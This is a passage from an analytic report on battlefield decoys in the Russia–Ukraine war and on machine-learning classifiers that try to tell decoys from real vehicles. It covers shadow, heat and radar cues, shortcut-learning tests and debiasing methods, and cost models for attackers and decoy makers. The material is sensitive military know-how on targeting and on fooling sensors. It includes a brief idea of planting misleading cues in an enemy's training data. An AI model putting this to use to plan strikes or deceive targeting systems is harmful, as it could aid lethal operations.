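This cue's strength varies with the sun. At noon in Crimea, a tail fin six metres high casts a shadow about 15 metres long in late December but little more than 2 metres long in late June. Under thick cloud it casts none, so a classifier that relied on shadows would mistake real aircraft for painted ones. The cue is also weaker for low objects such as a submarine in port, whose hull barely rises above the water and casts little shadow. Forces News' *Pretend planes and silhouettes of subs* includes a satellite picture of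 a Russian submarine in port beside a painted silhouette.

A three-dimensional mock-up casts a shadow, unlike a painted aircraft. Russia has used inflatable fighters at some of its northern airfields, according to Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield*. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) also mentions inflatable aircraft. But Russia was already buying inflatable decoys before its full-scale invasion in 2022, and a limited search found no airfield where a mock-up had replaced a painted aircraft.

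Texture is better documented. Africk (2024), in *Russia adds decoys to air bases near Ukraine*, describes white aircraft shapes that appeared at Yeysk air base in the summer of 2023. Russia later painted them to resemble fighters, adding texture to decoys that had only an outline. Africk still found such decoys unconvincing in sharp satellite images. Paint cannot add height, so the decoys would still have lacked a shadow.

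Africk suggests that the paintings, which may not have been meant to fool satellites, could mislead attack drones that use basic cameras to recognise aircraft by shape. The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024) gives the same explanation and says the tactic probably prevented some attacks. This is a judgement about the drones' cameras and software rather than a count of failed attacks.

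Britain has copied texture more directly. Its specialists photograph the equipment that Britain sends to Ukraine, print the pictures on special materials and ship them as flat-pack decoys, according to RBC-Ukraine's *UK sends decoy tanks to Ukraine*. Colonel Olly Todd, who works on the programme, said the decoys "look just like the real thing". A classifier might still be able to distinguish them from real vehicles by their shading, because the printed light and shade stay fixed as the sun moves.

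### Seams and sagging wings

We found no public source describing a ground decoy that was given away by a visible seam. The nearest cases involve errors of shape. In January 2026, a drone from the Russian unit Rubicon flew about 200 kilometres to hit what looked like an F-16 fighter at a Ukrainian airfield. Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* (2026) points out that the aircraft in the drone's video had drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape. SOFX's *Russia’s Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* (2026) reports that Rubicon itself confirmed it was a decoy.

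The flaws were visible in the attacker's video, but the drone still hit the decoy. The operator may have missed the flaws, noticed them too late or decided the aircraft was worth hitting anyway. A cue an analyst can find in a paused video may help little in the last seconds of an attack.

Ukraine's military mocked Russia for inflatable tanks that had deflated in position, according to Metinvest (2023), a Ukrainian steel company whose employees build decoys. Metinvest's own team regularly updates its models to make them more realistic, but the company does not identify a flaw that it corrected.

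### Engine heat

Plywood copies of the M777 howitzer are among the Ukrainian army's most popular decoys, according to the BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns*. A truck tows the real gun, which has no engine, so an unheated copy differs little in heat from the real gun until that gun fires and its barrel warms. A tank is harder to imitate because its engine gives off heat. In June 2023, a Russian drone appeared to destroy a Ukrainian tank in a large explosion, but a laughing Ukrainian soldier then revealed that the tank was made of wood, and the BBC does not mention a heater in it.

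Other decoys give off some heat. Viktor Talanov builds a heat source into the inflatable decoys he designs, and the Russian company Rusbal sells devices that imitate the heat of engines. Russian volunteers have wrapped heating wire around dummy soldiers to deceive thermal cameras.

A decoy's heater copies only part of a vehicle's uneven heat pattern. A thick steel hull also warms and cools more slowly than thin fabric as the weather changes. A classifier that only checks for a warm spot might mistake the heated decoy for a vehicle, while one that compares the whole pattern over several hours could still pick up signs that it is a decoy.

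Forces News describes a Russian video in which a drone homes in on one of Talanov's decoys, an inflatable M270 rocket launcher. The video is good evidence that the decoy attracted a weapon, but not that its heat source was the reason, because the drone's operator could have chosen it by its outline in an ordinary camera image.

### Tracks and other traces of use

Decoy crews can add tracks around a decoy without changing the decoy itself. An officer in Ukraine's 33rd Mechanised Brigade told the BBC that a visiting commander had mistaken a decoy position for a real one and demanded to know who had ordered the howitzers there. A convincing position includes wheel ruts, ammunition crates and toilets.

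The same officer described removing real weapons, such as mortars, after use and putting decoys in their place. The traces on the ground are genuine, so a classifier that had learned to recognise real weapons by their surroundings would detect the same cues around the decoys.

Poor placement makes a decoy less convincing. In Business Insider's *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine*, a Russian decoy tank stands in the open with almost no cover and no other vehicles nearby, and the retired British colonel Hamish de Bretton Gordon calls the deception "not credible". British defence intelligence reported in April 2024 that Russian helicopters had given away the painted fighters at some airfields by landing on them. A classifier that examines one image at a time would miss this evidence unless the image showed a helicopter on top of a painted fighter.

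### Radar return

Paint on tarmac has no height for a radar to detect. The War Zone's *Tu-95 Decoys Are Being Painted On Russian Air Base's Apron* notes that commercially available radar images would help expose Russia's painted bombers. An ordinary inflatable has the right height, but its fabric reflects much less radar energy than steel.

Rusbal sells reflectors to make up for this. How well a reflector works depends on the radar's resolution. A tank hull about 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide fits inside one cell of an image with 10-metre resolution, so brightness is almost the only cue. At 1-metre resolution, the hull covers about 25 cells, and at 25 centimetres nearly 400. A classifier can then compare the arrangement of bright points, which is much harder to copy than total brightness.

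The best-documented decoys that copy a radar cue are aerial. Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed drones with armed Shaheds. The unarmed drones carry a lens that strengthens their radar echo (Maurin, 2026, *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*), and a Ukrainian air force spokesman told the BBC that they look the same as Shaheds on Ukrainian radars. The closest equivalents on the ground are the metal decoys that the Danish Armed Forces tested in June 2026.

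| Cue | Decoy that lacked it | Decoy meant to supply it | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | MiG-31s painted at Belbek | Inflatable aircraft | Reports of both, but no replacement at the same site |
| Texture | White shapes at Yeysk | The same shapes, painted as fighters | Satellite pictures studied by Africk |
| Seams | None found; the fake F-16 had errors of shape | None found | None |
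| Engine heat | Wooden tank, with no heater reported | Talanov's inflatables with a heat source | A designer's description |
| Tracks | Lone tank in the open, a fault of placement | Howitzer decoys among wheel ruts and crates | A Ukrainian officer's account |
| Radar return | Painted bombers | Metal decoys in Denmark | ICEYE's account, without detection rates |

Only the texture row compares the same decoys before and after a change. The other rows pair different objects, often from different armies, so they show that a remedy exists but not that anyone introduced it because the enemy had learned to use the cue.

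### Chinese inflatables in Russian service

In November 2026, The Telegraph reported that Russia was using inflatable decoys from China. Militarnyi's account names one manufacturer, Gauss, which advertises models that imitate the heat and radio signatures of real equipment as well as its appearance. Some of the inflatable aircraft cost only a few hundred dollars.

Journalists found listings for the decoys on Chinese and Russian online marketplaces, and Militarnyi says earlier reports had confirmed that Russia used at least some Chinese decoys. The claims about the decoys' signatures come from the manufacturer. Militarnyi cites no measurements of those signatures and no strike on a Gauss decoy. Forces News writes, without naming a source, that Chinese decoys are "not considered that convincing".

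The scale of the purchases is also uncertain. Militarnyi reports that Russia imported at least 10 billion roubles' worth of goods from China under a customs code that the decoy makers use. 24 Kanal's *120 мільйонів на надувні літаки й танки* (2026) puts the imports at $120 million since February 2022 and attributes the figure to the trade-data company Import Genius. Both outlets relay The Telegraph, so they do not confirm each other. The code also covers civilian inflatables and equipment for sports and tourism, so the total is not an estimate of spending on decoys. For comparison, Russian media put the country's 2021 purchases of inflatable decoys at at least 48 million roubles.

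Gauss's catalogue also includes inflatable hangars and camouflage shelters whose heat signatures suggest that real equipment is inside. A shelter hides the shape, texture and seams of whatever it covers, so its maker does not have to copy them. If real vehicles stand under similar shelters, a classifier cannot use those cues for either class, and the real target resembles the decoy, as a warhead does inside a balloon.

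### The Danish trial

In this trial, ICEYE's satellites took pictures of the metal decoys, other decoys and concealed equipment. More than a hundred people from Denmark's defence ministry, armed forces, procurement agency and intelligence services attended the demonstration.

ICEYE attributes its ability to distinguish decoys to sharp images, repeated passes with the beam at different angles, and its recognition software. The repeated passes are the most relevant to metal decoys. A vehicle's echo changes with the viewing angle because different surfaces and corners face the radar, so a decoy that matches the real vehicle from one side may not match it from another. Several passes can therefore reveal a difference that one would miss. The software can use that difference only if it has learned what real vehicles look like from those angles, and Shaya's networks did much worse at angles missing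 from their training data.

The images help ICEYE refine its recognition models and can help the Danish forces improve their protective methods and identify enemy decoys. An image that helps a decoy maker find remaining flaws therefore also helps a classifier learn them. Since radar images are available commercially, other decoy makers could in principle inspect their own work in the same way.

An exercise also provides reliable labels, because the people who set out the objects know which are decoys. Labels from a war are less certain. ICEYE writes that every image it collects and every target it classifies "improves the next", but does not explain how it checks those classifications. If the software labels a decoy as real and that label is added to the training data, the next version becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

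ICEYE, which has a commercial interest in the result, does not report detection rates, the number of decoys, the sharpness of the images, or whether the metal decoys fooled the software before it was trained on them. The Danish general's remark about distinguishing targets day and night does not provide this information, because it does not mention decoys.

The most useful missing figure is the detection rate of the earlier model, which had never seen the metal decoys. A good result from the refined model would be less informative, because that model might have learned those particular decoys or the ground they stood on.

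### Several sensors, several copies

Cameras, thermal sensors and radar record different properties, so a decoy made for one may not work against another. Paint can give a decoy the right colour without much effect on its heat or radar return. Radar waves can pass through thin fabric and reflect from metal underneath, and the strength of the echo depends on the size, shape and orientation of the reflecting parts.

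Forces News confuses heat with radar return when it writes that Talanov's heat source gives a decoy "an infra-red signature that on radar resembles the real thing". Heat does not make fabric reflect microwaves. The German experiment provides measured evidence of the difference, since its decoy was built for optical and infrared sensors and failed to fool a radar classifier.

Requirements for different sensors can also conflict. Bare metal improves the radar return but emits infrared weakly, so it can look too cold. A heater needs power and maintenance. Reflectors add weight to an inflatable, whose main advantages are that a crew can carry it easily and set it up in minutes. The heater and reflectors also have to be in the right places, because a hot engine at one end and a strong radar echo from the wrong end would give a classifier that uses both sensors a new cue.

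Public prices fit this explanation. Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024) mentions a $30 imitation of the Stugna, a Ukrainian anti-tank missile launcher, and the BBC reports $500 to $600 for a plywood M777. Hémez's range for an imitation tank that also copies heat or radar signatures starts at €30,000. These decoys imitate different weapons, so some of the price difference comes from size and complexity, and the prices do not show how much an added cue costs.

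A decoy maker has little reason to pay for fooling a second sensor until the enemy uses one. Suppose a simple decoy costs $600 and one that fools several sensors costs $30,000, the price of 50 simple ones. If the expensive decoy is certain to draw one shot, the 50 simple ones draw as many on average when the enemy fires at one in 50 of them, though they need more crews and positions. If a classifier rejected 99 percent of simple decoys but was still fooled by the expensive one, the 50 simple decoys would draw an average of only half a shot, and the expensive decoy would be the better value.

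### What a strike on a decoy proves

Decoy makers often cite strikes as proof that their products work. Pavlo Narozhny, whose volunteer group Reaktyvna Poshta makes M777 decoys, told the BBC that one of them had survived hits by at least 14 Lancet drones over more than a year. He put the price of a Lancet at about $35,000, which means Russia spent about $490,000 attacking a decoy that cost no more than $600, plus repairs with tape and screws.

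These strikes do not show that anyone was sure the howitzer was real. If Russia values a real one at, say, $2 million, then under the firing rule from the first section, firing a $35,000 Lancet is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real target exceeds 1.75 percent. An operator who correctly thought the object was 95 percent likely to be a decoy should still fire, unless the drone had a better use elsewhere. An operator can thus classify a decoy well and still strike it because the threshold for firing is low.

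The record is also selective, because decoys that the enemy recognised and ignored rarely produce a video or a story. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) opens with a soldier delighted that the Russians have destroyed his fake howitzer, which has an aluminium barrel. Nobody can calculate a decoy detection rate from the strikes without knowing how many decoys enemy drones flew over and left alone.

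### Automatic classifiers in the war

People made nearly all the identifications described above. Anderson and Africk studied satellite pictures, British intelligence analysts noticed the helicopters, and Rubicon acknowledged that its F-16 was fake. According to Euromaidan Press's summary of a report in *The Times*, Russia's drones and satellites can tell traditional inflatables from real equipment. The summary doesn't specify whether software or human analysts make the identification.

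Many drones with machine vision do not classify decoys. According to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, such drones could store an image of a target and follow it, but could not independently distinguish targets. If an operator selects an inflatable tank, the drone will follow it, and the resulting strike reflects the operator's mistake or gamble.

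CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* is more positive, reporting that recognition software can lock on to targets about 1 kilometre away in combat and up to 2 kilometres away in ideal conditions. It also reports that AI counters decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. The software needs continuous updates from the battlefield as the enemy adapts. The two assessments may describe different systems, and neither gives a decoy detection rate.

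The most specific claim came from Ukraine's defence ministry, which said in June 2026 that a network aboard medium-range attack drones separates decoys from real equipment by comparing an object's geometry, surface and engine heat (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*, 2026). The ministry mentions optical cameras but does not explain how the drone measures heat, which would normally require a thermal sensor.

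Decoy makers already advertise products that copy geometry, surface and heat, though they may be exaggerating. A network that uses these three cues can be fooled unless the decoy fails to match at least one of them and the network gives that cue enough weight. The ministry does not report the weights or any test on redesigned decoys.

Human control makes drone strikes on decoys harder to interpret. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* reports that a spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence innovation platform, insisted that a human always authorises drone strikes. Operators of the Hornet drone system can confirm or change targets that the software has already identified. When such a drone hits a decoy, an observer cannot tell whether the software made the error, the operator overruled it, or both were mistaken.

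The zebra stripes are a different tactic, because they go on real trucks. Russia has also placed car tyres on the wings of real bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that this would give many computer vision models "difficulty identifying that that's a plane", according to The Defense Post. Both are meant to make software miss a real target. They suggest that armies expect to face automatic recognition, but they don't show how it handles decoys.

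A limited search found no published test of a trained classifier on these physical ground decoys. A related study, *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), tests a detector on real military vehicles under foliage, netting and multispectral camouflage. The researchers had only 24 training pictures for each of 15 vehicle types and found camouflaged pictures of seven of the types. For multispectral camouflage, they found 69 pictures of four types. Most of the camouflaged pictures are close-ups from ground level, unlike the view from a drone. A public collection pairing real vehicles with successive versions of their decoys would probably be even harder to assemble.

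Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and then founded a decoy company, expects a new decoy to have a "window of first exposure" when it may fool a classifier, before a system trained on confirmed examples labels it as fake. He presents this effect on classifiers as a proposal, not an observed result. The window's length would depend on how quickly the enemy confirms that the object is a decoy, retrains its software and updates its drones. No public source gives those times.

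## Finding the cue a classifier uses and reducing its dependence on it

The owner of a classifier can find out how it handles a redesigned decoy before an enemy builds one. Four tests, ordered from least to most demanding, help show which cue the classifier depends on, and several training methods aim to reduce that dependence. Most of the measurements below come from everyday photographs, medical images and sound recordings. Two of the studies used radar or infrared images, but none of the studies tested decoys.

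### Remove, swap, rebuild

The background-only test, which Shaya ran on the radar images, takes the least effort. It shows whether the surroundings predict the label, but not whether the original classifier uses them, and it misses cues on the object itself.

The next test removes one cue and keeps everything else the same, as speech researchers did when they trimmed silence. Testers could give every vehicle the same neutral heat pattern. If accuracy falls, the classifier was probably using heat, although the unfamiliar kind of image may also have caused errors. If accuracy does not fall, the classifier may still fail against a faked heat pattern, as the two-cue example showed.

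A removal test also needs a control. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers on clips in which one sound always came with another, such as birdsong with wind, then tested them on clips with and without the companion sound. The score for birdsong, an average of the accuracy on bird clips and on all other clips, fell from 0.89 with wind to 0.71 without it. But a classifier trained on birdsong without wind also did worse on the windless clips, scoring 0.76, compared with 0.85 on the windy ones. The windless clips were apparently harder, which may explain almost half of the fall.

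The result for liquid sounds, which always came with a woman's voice in training, is more convincing. The classifier's score fell from 0.85 to 0.58 without the voice, while the control classifier scored 0.83 on both sets of clips. The classifier for barking dogs showed no sign of using the ticking clocks that accompanied every bark in training, so a correlation in the data does not always become a shortcut.

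A cue-swap test comes closer to what a decoy maker does. For example, testers can paste a real target's heat pattern onto the image of a decoy. They should also make the reverse swap, to see whether the classifier would reject a tank with a cold engine. The edit has to be clean, because a visible edge around the pasted region could become a new cue.

Swapping one cue at a time can miss cues that back each other up. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a set of pictures with two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. The network has to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95 percent of the cars had a matching background and 95 percent had a matching object, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car.

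A standard network was 97.6 percent accurate on pictures with the same mix. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was wrong for the car and by 11.2 points when only the object was wrong. When both were wrong, it fell by 69.2 points, far more than the two losses combined. A decoy classifier that used both a seam and uniform heat could pass a separate swap test for each and still fail when a maker fixed both flaws.

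The most expensive test is to rebuild the decoy with the cue copied. A physical copy can change features that an edited image would not, such as when a heater warms the wrong part of the hull or a reflector alters the outline. The testers should fix the classifier's settings beforehand, place old decoys, new decoys and real vehicles on the same ground, and count missed decoys and rejected targets separately. The result still covers only one redesign, and probably only a few copies of it.

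### Why a saliency map is weaker evidence

Saliency maps, such as the Grad-CAM heat maps of radar images, are popular because they require no edited images or new decoys. But they show where the influential pixels are, not which property of those pixels mattered. If the map highlights a tank's engine, the network could be using the engine's temperature, its shape or the texture of the metal around it. A swap can separate these possibilities because it changes the temperature but not the shape or texture.

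Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, also point out that the maps can look sensible for images that lack the shortcut, even though the network relies on it in other images. An engineer may therefore have to inspect many maps before finding a suspicious one.

Software can sort the maps into groups of similar ones, but this worked poorly when the shortcut was subtle or exceptions were rare. Delzer and Bender used one such method, SpRAy, on portraits in which the strength of a watermark predicted whether the person was smiling. In one of the small groups, only 20 percent of the images had the right watermark label. On another set of portraits, where gender predicted hair colour, SpRAy often grouped the pictures by background colour instead.

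Bolaños and colleagues had more success with sound. They isolated the moments that most influenced each answer, used several language models to describe them and kept the descriptions that recurred. This method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts the classifiers had learned. It described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound".

Saliency maps are most useful for suggesting what to test. Li and colleagues noticed that many pictures of cardboard boxes in ImageNet carried a Chinese watermark, and maps showed that a widely used network, ResNet-50, focused on it. To measure how much the watermark mattered, they added a similar one to every test picture. The network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent, while its accuracy on cardboard boxes rose by 40 points.

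### Varied backgrounds and causal regularisation

Once engineers know that a radar classifier uses the ground, they can vary the ground in its training images or add a penalty meant to weaken the ground's influence. Random cropping is a common way to vary the images. A-ConvNet, a radar recognition network, trains on squares of 88 by 88 pixels cut from larger MSTAR images. Each image yields 1,681 different squares, each with the vehicle in a slightly different place.

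Dong and colleagues compared cropping with the penalty they call a causal interventional regulariser. A second network assigns a weight to each feature that the main network extracts, which is meant to strengthen features of the vehicle and suppress features of the ground. Training then minimises

total loss = error with the original features + λ × error with the weighted features

where λ controls how much the penalty counts. A λ of 0.1 worked best.

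On MSTAR's standard test, the penalty raised the accuracy of VGG16, an older image network, from 92.8 to 98.6 percent. A-ConvNet reached 98.4 percent with cropping alone and 99.2 percent with cropping and the penalty. The penalty also raised VGG16's accuracy from 96.4 to 98.4 percent when the radar pointed down at 30 degrees instead of 17, and from 90.9 to 94.0 percent on unfamiliar versions of the T-72 tank.

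These accuracy gains are real but are poor evidence that the networks rely less on the ground. Since MSTAR's training and test images share the same ground cues, a network could improve by using them more. The formula does not identify which features belong to the vehicle. The second network learns its weights from the same labels, and could give a high weight to any patch of grass that predicts them. It also adds capacity, which alone might have improved accuracy. Dong and colleagues did not run a background-only test on the corrected networks or move the vehicles to new ground.

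Cropping has a similar limit because it shifts the vehicle within the image but leaves it on the same grass. A stronger method would cut out the vehicle and its shadow and paste them onto images of ground from many other sites. This would break the link between ground and label, but it could damage the echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground. A limited search found no study that trained a radar classifier this way and then measured its accuracy at a new site.

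### Training for the worst group

Group-robust training requires someone to label the shortcut as well as the class. For a decoy classifier that might depend on heat, this gives four groups: warm targets, cold targets, unheated decoys and heated decoys. Standard training minimises the average error, which depends mostly on the common groups. Group-robust training instead looks for the network with the smallest value of

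max over groups g of (average error on group g)

In practice, the software gives more weight to whichever groups currently have large errors.

The matching measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, because average accuracy can hide a failure in a rare group. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on ever smaller random samples of bird photographs in which the background predicted the type of bird. Average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. They also found that choosing a training sample with a weaker correlation did not reliably produce a more robust network.

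*UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) compiles figures showing that group-robust training on UrbanCars raised worst-group accuracy from 28.4 to 75.2 percent but lowered average accuracy from 97.6 to 91.6 percent. The paper's own method, which trains a pair of models and needs no group labels, reached 71.6 percent on the worst group and 98.2 percent on average, so labels help but may not be essential.

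Last-layer retraining takes much less computation. Engineers retrain only the final layer of a trained network, using a small set of examples with equal numbers from every group. This makes sense if the network has already extracted the better cue but gives it too little weight, as Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments suggest. On UrbanCars, however, accuracy was still only about 45 percent on pictures where both shortcuts were wrong, even when retraining used labels for both shortcuts.

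### The 2026 comparison of correction methods

Decoy trials are likely to contain few exceptions to the usual cue, such as heated dummies. Delzer and Bender tested correction methods under similar conditions. Most of their tasks had only 800 training images, with eight in each rare group. The table gives accuracy for four of their nine tests, averaged with equal weight for each group. They supplied correct group labels for last-layer retraining and group-robust training.

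| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group-robust training | Counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, with background brightness as the shortcut | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces, with a watermark as the shortcut | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Cancer in tissue, with the hospital's colour tint as the shortcut | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |
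| Growth stage of ovarian follicles, with size as the shortcut | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

Last-layer retraining did little in the first test, partly because the network had already memorised the few exceptions. The network classified all 32 images in the balanced set correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. The method worked well on the follicle data, where the smallest group had 93 images. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that last-layer retraining normally uses images held back from the original training, and that doing so might have improved its results. They also applied group-robust training to networks that had already learned the shortcut, although engineers usually apply it from the start.

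The counterfactual method had the highest average in six of the nine tests. It uses an image generator to alter each training picture until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the object has really changed class. If it has not, the method adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label.

For a decoy classifier, the generator might add a warm engine to a picture of a dummy, changing the classifier's answer from "dummy" to "real". An analyst would correct the label back to "dummy", and the classifier would train on the corrected example. The method thus simulates redesigned decoys before anyone builds them.

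Its lead warrants caution for three reasons. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, whereas an army would need analysts who could judge generated infrared or radar images. Bender also helped develop the method. In the tissue test above, the method did not improve average accuracy, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2 percent.

A shortage of exceptions also makes it hard to choose between methods. Engineers use a validation set to pick settings, and in most of these tests it had only two images in each rare group. Accuracy on such a group can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, so one image classified correctly by chance can decide which version they keep. A decoy trial with two heated dummies in its validation set would have the same problem.

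### Blocking gradients in infrared detection

Engineers can also try to prevent shortcuts through the network's design. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *You Only Look Omni Gradient Backpropagation for Moving Infrared Small Target Detection* for detectors of tiny moving objects in infrared video. These objects cover so few pixels that the later layers of a network can lose them. A direct connection from an early, detailed layer to the output restores the detail, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it also encourages the network to memorise simple patterns from the training videos.

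Their solution lets the detail flow forward through the new connection but blocks the training signal from flowing back, so the early layer is trained only through the longer route.

The measured benefit of the block, which is meant to prevent shortcuts, is small. On one public collection, the original detector scored 71.55 out of 100 for finding objects. Adding the connection that supplies extra detail raised the score to 81.40, and then adding the block raised it to 82.86. The comparison included no decoys and no test that altered a cue, so it does not show which shortcut the block prevented, if any.

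### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

In their Whac-A-Mole paper, Li and colleagues applied group-robust training to UrbanCars, using labels for the background, the object beside the car, or both. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when these cues did not match the car.

| Training | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
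| Group-robust, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group-robust, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group-robust, both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With background labels only, the network depended much less on the background but more than twice as much on the object. Object labels had the reverse effect. In each case, the network relied more on the unlabelled shortcut because it was still an easy way to sort the training pictures.

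The same problem affected methods that infer the shortcut from a network's early mistakes, because the network learned the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the training data, 82.6 percent of the network's answers matched the background and 60.6 percent matched the object. After two passes, both figures were between 71 and 72 percent. A method applied after the first pass therefore detected mainly the background shortcut.

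Li and colleagues' own remedy is the Last Layer Ensemble. They altered training pictures by swapping backgrounds and objects between classes, then trained a separate final layer on each kind of alteration. Another small classifier estimates which alteration a new picture resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. The method needs no labels for individual pictures, but somebody has to list the shortcuts in advance. For decoys, an incomplete list could leave the classifier dependent on whichever flaw the engineers overlooked.

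A later test found that some corrections lower worst-group accuracy when there are two shortcuts. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to sort the UrbanCars pictures using features from CLIP, a large pretrained model that links images and text. Without correction, its worst-group accuracy was 38.7 percent. PRISM, a method that asks a language model to name likely shortcuts and then removes the matching directions from the features, lowered this to 3.2 percent. Even when the researchers told PRISM what the shortcuts were, accuracy reached only 17.7 percent.

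Mertia and colleagues call this another case of the Whac-A-Mole problem. In CLIP's features, the directions for background and object overlap, so removing one leaves part of the other behind. But their figures do not show the trade-off that Li and colleagues found. Even with the correct shortcuts named, PRISM did worse than no correction on the worst groups for both background and object. It seems to have removed information about the cars themselves, as Mertia and colleagues also suggest.

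Their alternative looks for pairs of pictures from different classes that CLIP places unusually close together, so no one has to name the shortcuts. Of the pairs it selected, 94.8 percent shared a background type or an object type, compared with 18.1 percent of all pairs from different classes. The method then learns to move the selected pairs apart, and worst-group accuracy rose to 81.2 percent. It needs training pictures that are exceptions to the shortcut. For example, if no decoy in the training set has a warm engine, the method has no warm decoy to separate from a warm tank.

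### Accepting an object only if both cues pass

Changing the decision rule can also reduce dependence on one cue without retraining a network. In the two-cue example, the classifier added up 3 × heat + shape, so a convincing heat pattern could outweigh a poor shape. Suppose it instead accepts an object as real only if heat and shape are each above 0. A real target passes on heat 93.3 percent of the time and on shape 69.1 percent. Because the cues are independent, it passes both 0.933 × 0.691 = 64.5 percent of the time. A decoy with copied heat passes on heat just as often but on shape only 30.9 percent of the time. It therefore passes both 0.933 × 0.309 = 29 percent of the time, so the rule detects 71 percent of these decoys.

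| Objects | Weighted score | Both cues must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets accepted | 94% | 64.5% |
| Original decoys detected | 94% | 98% |
| Decoys with copied heat detected | 10% | 71% |
| Decoys with copied shape detected | 90% | 95% |
| Decoys with both copied detected | 6% | 35% |

Some of the improvement comes from being stricter. With its threshold raised until it also accepted only 64.5 percent of real targets, the weighted score would detect 48 percent of the decoys with copied heat. The other 23 points come from not letting heat compensate for shape.

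The rule has a serious drawback, because it rejects more than a third of real targets. Suppose a munition costs a tenth of what a target is worth. The attacker then forgoes a net gain worth nine munitions for each real target left alone, and saves one munition for each decoy left alone. Compared with the weighted score, the stricter rule loses 30 percent of real targets and avoids 61 percent of shots at decoys with copied heat. It is therefore better for the attacker only if there are more than about 4.4 such decoys for every real target. If the munition cost half as much as the target, one decoy for every two targets would be enough.

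The shape cue causes most of the rejections of real targets because it is weak. Lowering its threshold to −0.5 would raise the share of real targets accepted to 79 percent but reduce detection of decoys with copied heat to 53 percent. Requiring both cues works best when each is strong enough to accept nearly all real targets by itself.

### When copying a cue pays

For the decoy maker, copying a cue is worthwhile when

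(detection rate before − detection rate after) × value of a diverted munition > added cost per decoy

Suppose diverting a munition is worth $20,000 (an invented figure) and the enemy fires at everything its classifier labels real. Copying heat lowers the weighted score's detection rate from 94 to 10 percent, so it is worth 0.84 × $20,000 = $16,800 per encounter, and the total gain grows if the decoy survives several encounters.

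| Cues copied | Worth against the weighted score | Worth against the both-cues rule |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | $16,800 | $5,300 |
| Shape | $900 | $500 |
| Heat and shape | $17,700 | $12,500 |

If a realistic heat source adds $8,000 to each decoy, it pays for itself in one engagement against the weighted score but not against the both-cues rule. The maker may still find it worthwhile to spend another $3,000 on shape and copy both cues, because the total of $11,000 is less than the $12,500 gained. The stricter both-cues rule makes copying only one cue less attractive, but it does not stop a maker who can afford to copy both.

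The calculation also depends on how confident the enemy must be that a target is real before firing. In the howitzer example, it was worth firing a cheap drone even at an object that was 95 percent likely to be a decoy. If the enemy fires at such objects anyway, a better copy has no value because it diverts no additional munitions. Copying is most useful when munitions are scarce or expensive enough that the enemy holds fire on suspected decoys.

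A maker could also plant a cue deliberately. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes accidental correlations from those that an adversary puts into the data on purpose. If a maker expects the enemy to train a classifier on pictures of its decoys, it could leave the same obvious flaw in all of them and remove it later. This would be cheaper than copying a difficult cue, though no public source reports that anyone has tried it with decoys. A cue that identifies every decoy in a collection may therefore not last.

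### Adding sensors

Adding a sensor can force a decoy maker to copy more cues, but only if the classifier uses that sensor's data. Wang and colleagues got better results by combining three kinds of image, but they used unaltered scale models, so their work does not show what would happen if somebody copied the cues in one kind of image.

If heat distinguishes real vehicles from decoys in nearly all the training examples, a network trained on infrared and radar images together may rely almost entirely on infrared. Shah and colleagues' networks similarly used the digit and ignored the photograph, but their pictures were not sensor data. A limited search found no study that measured this kind of reliance in a classifier of real and decoy vehicles.

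Testers could find out which sensor the classifier relies on by pairing the radar image of a decoy with the infrared image of a real target, taken from the same direction, and seeing which image determines the label. If the label always follows the infrared image, the radar adds expense but little protection. Switching the radar off is a weaker test because it shows how the classifier performs when a sensor fails, not when it gives misleading data.

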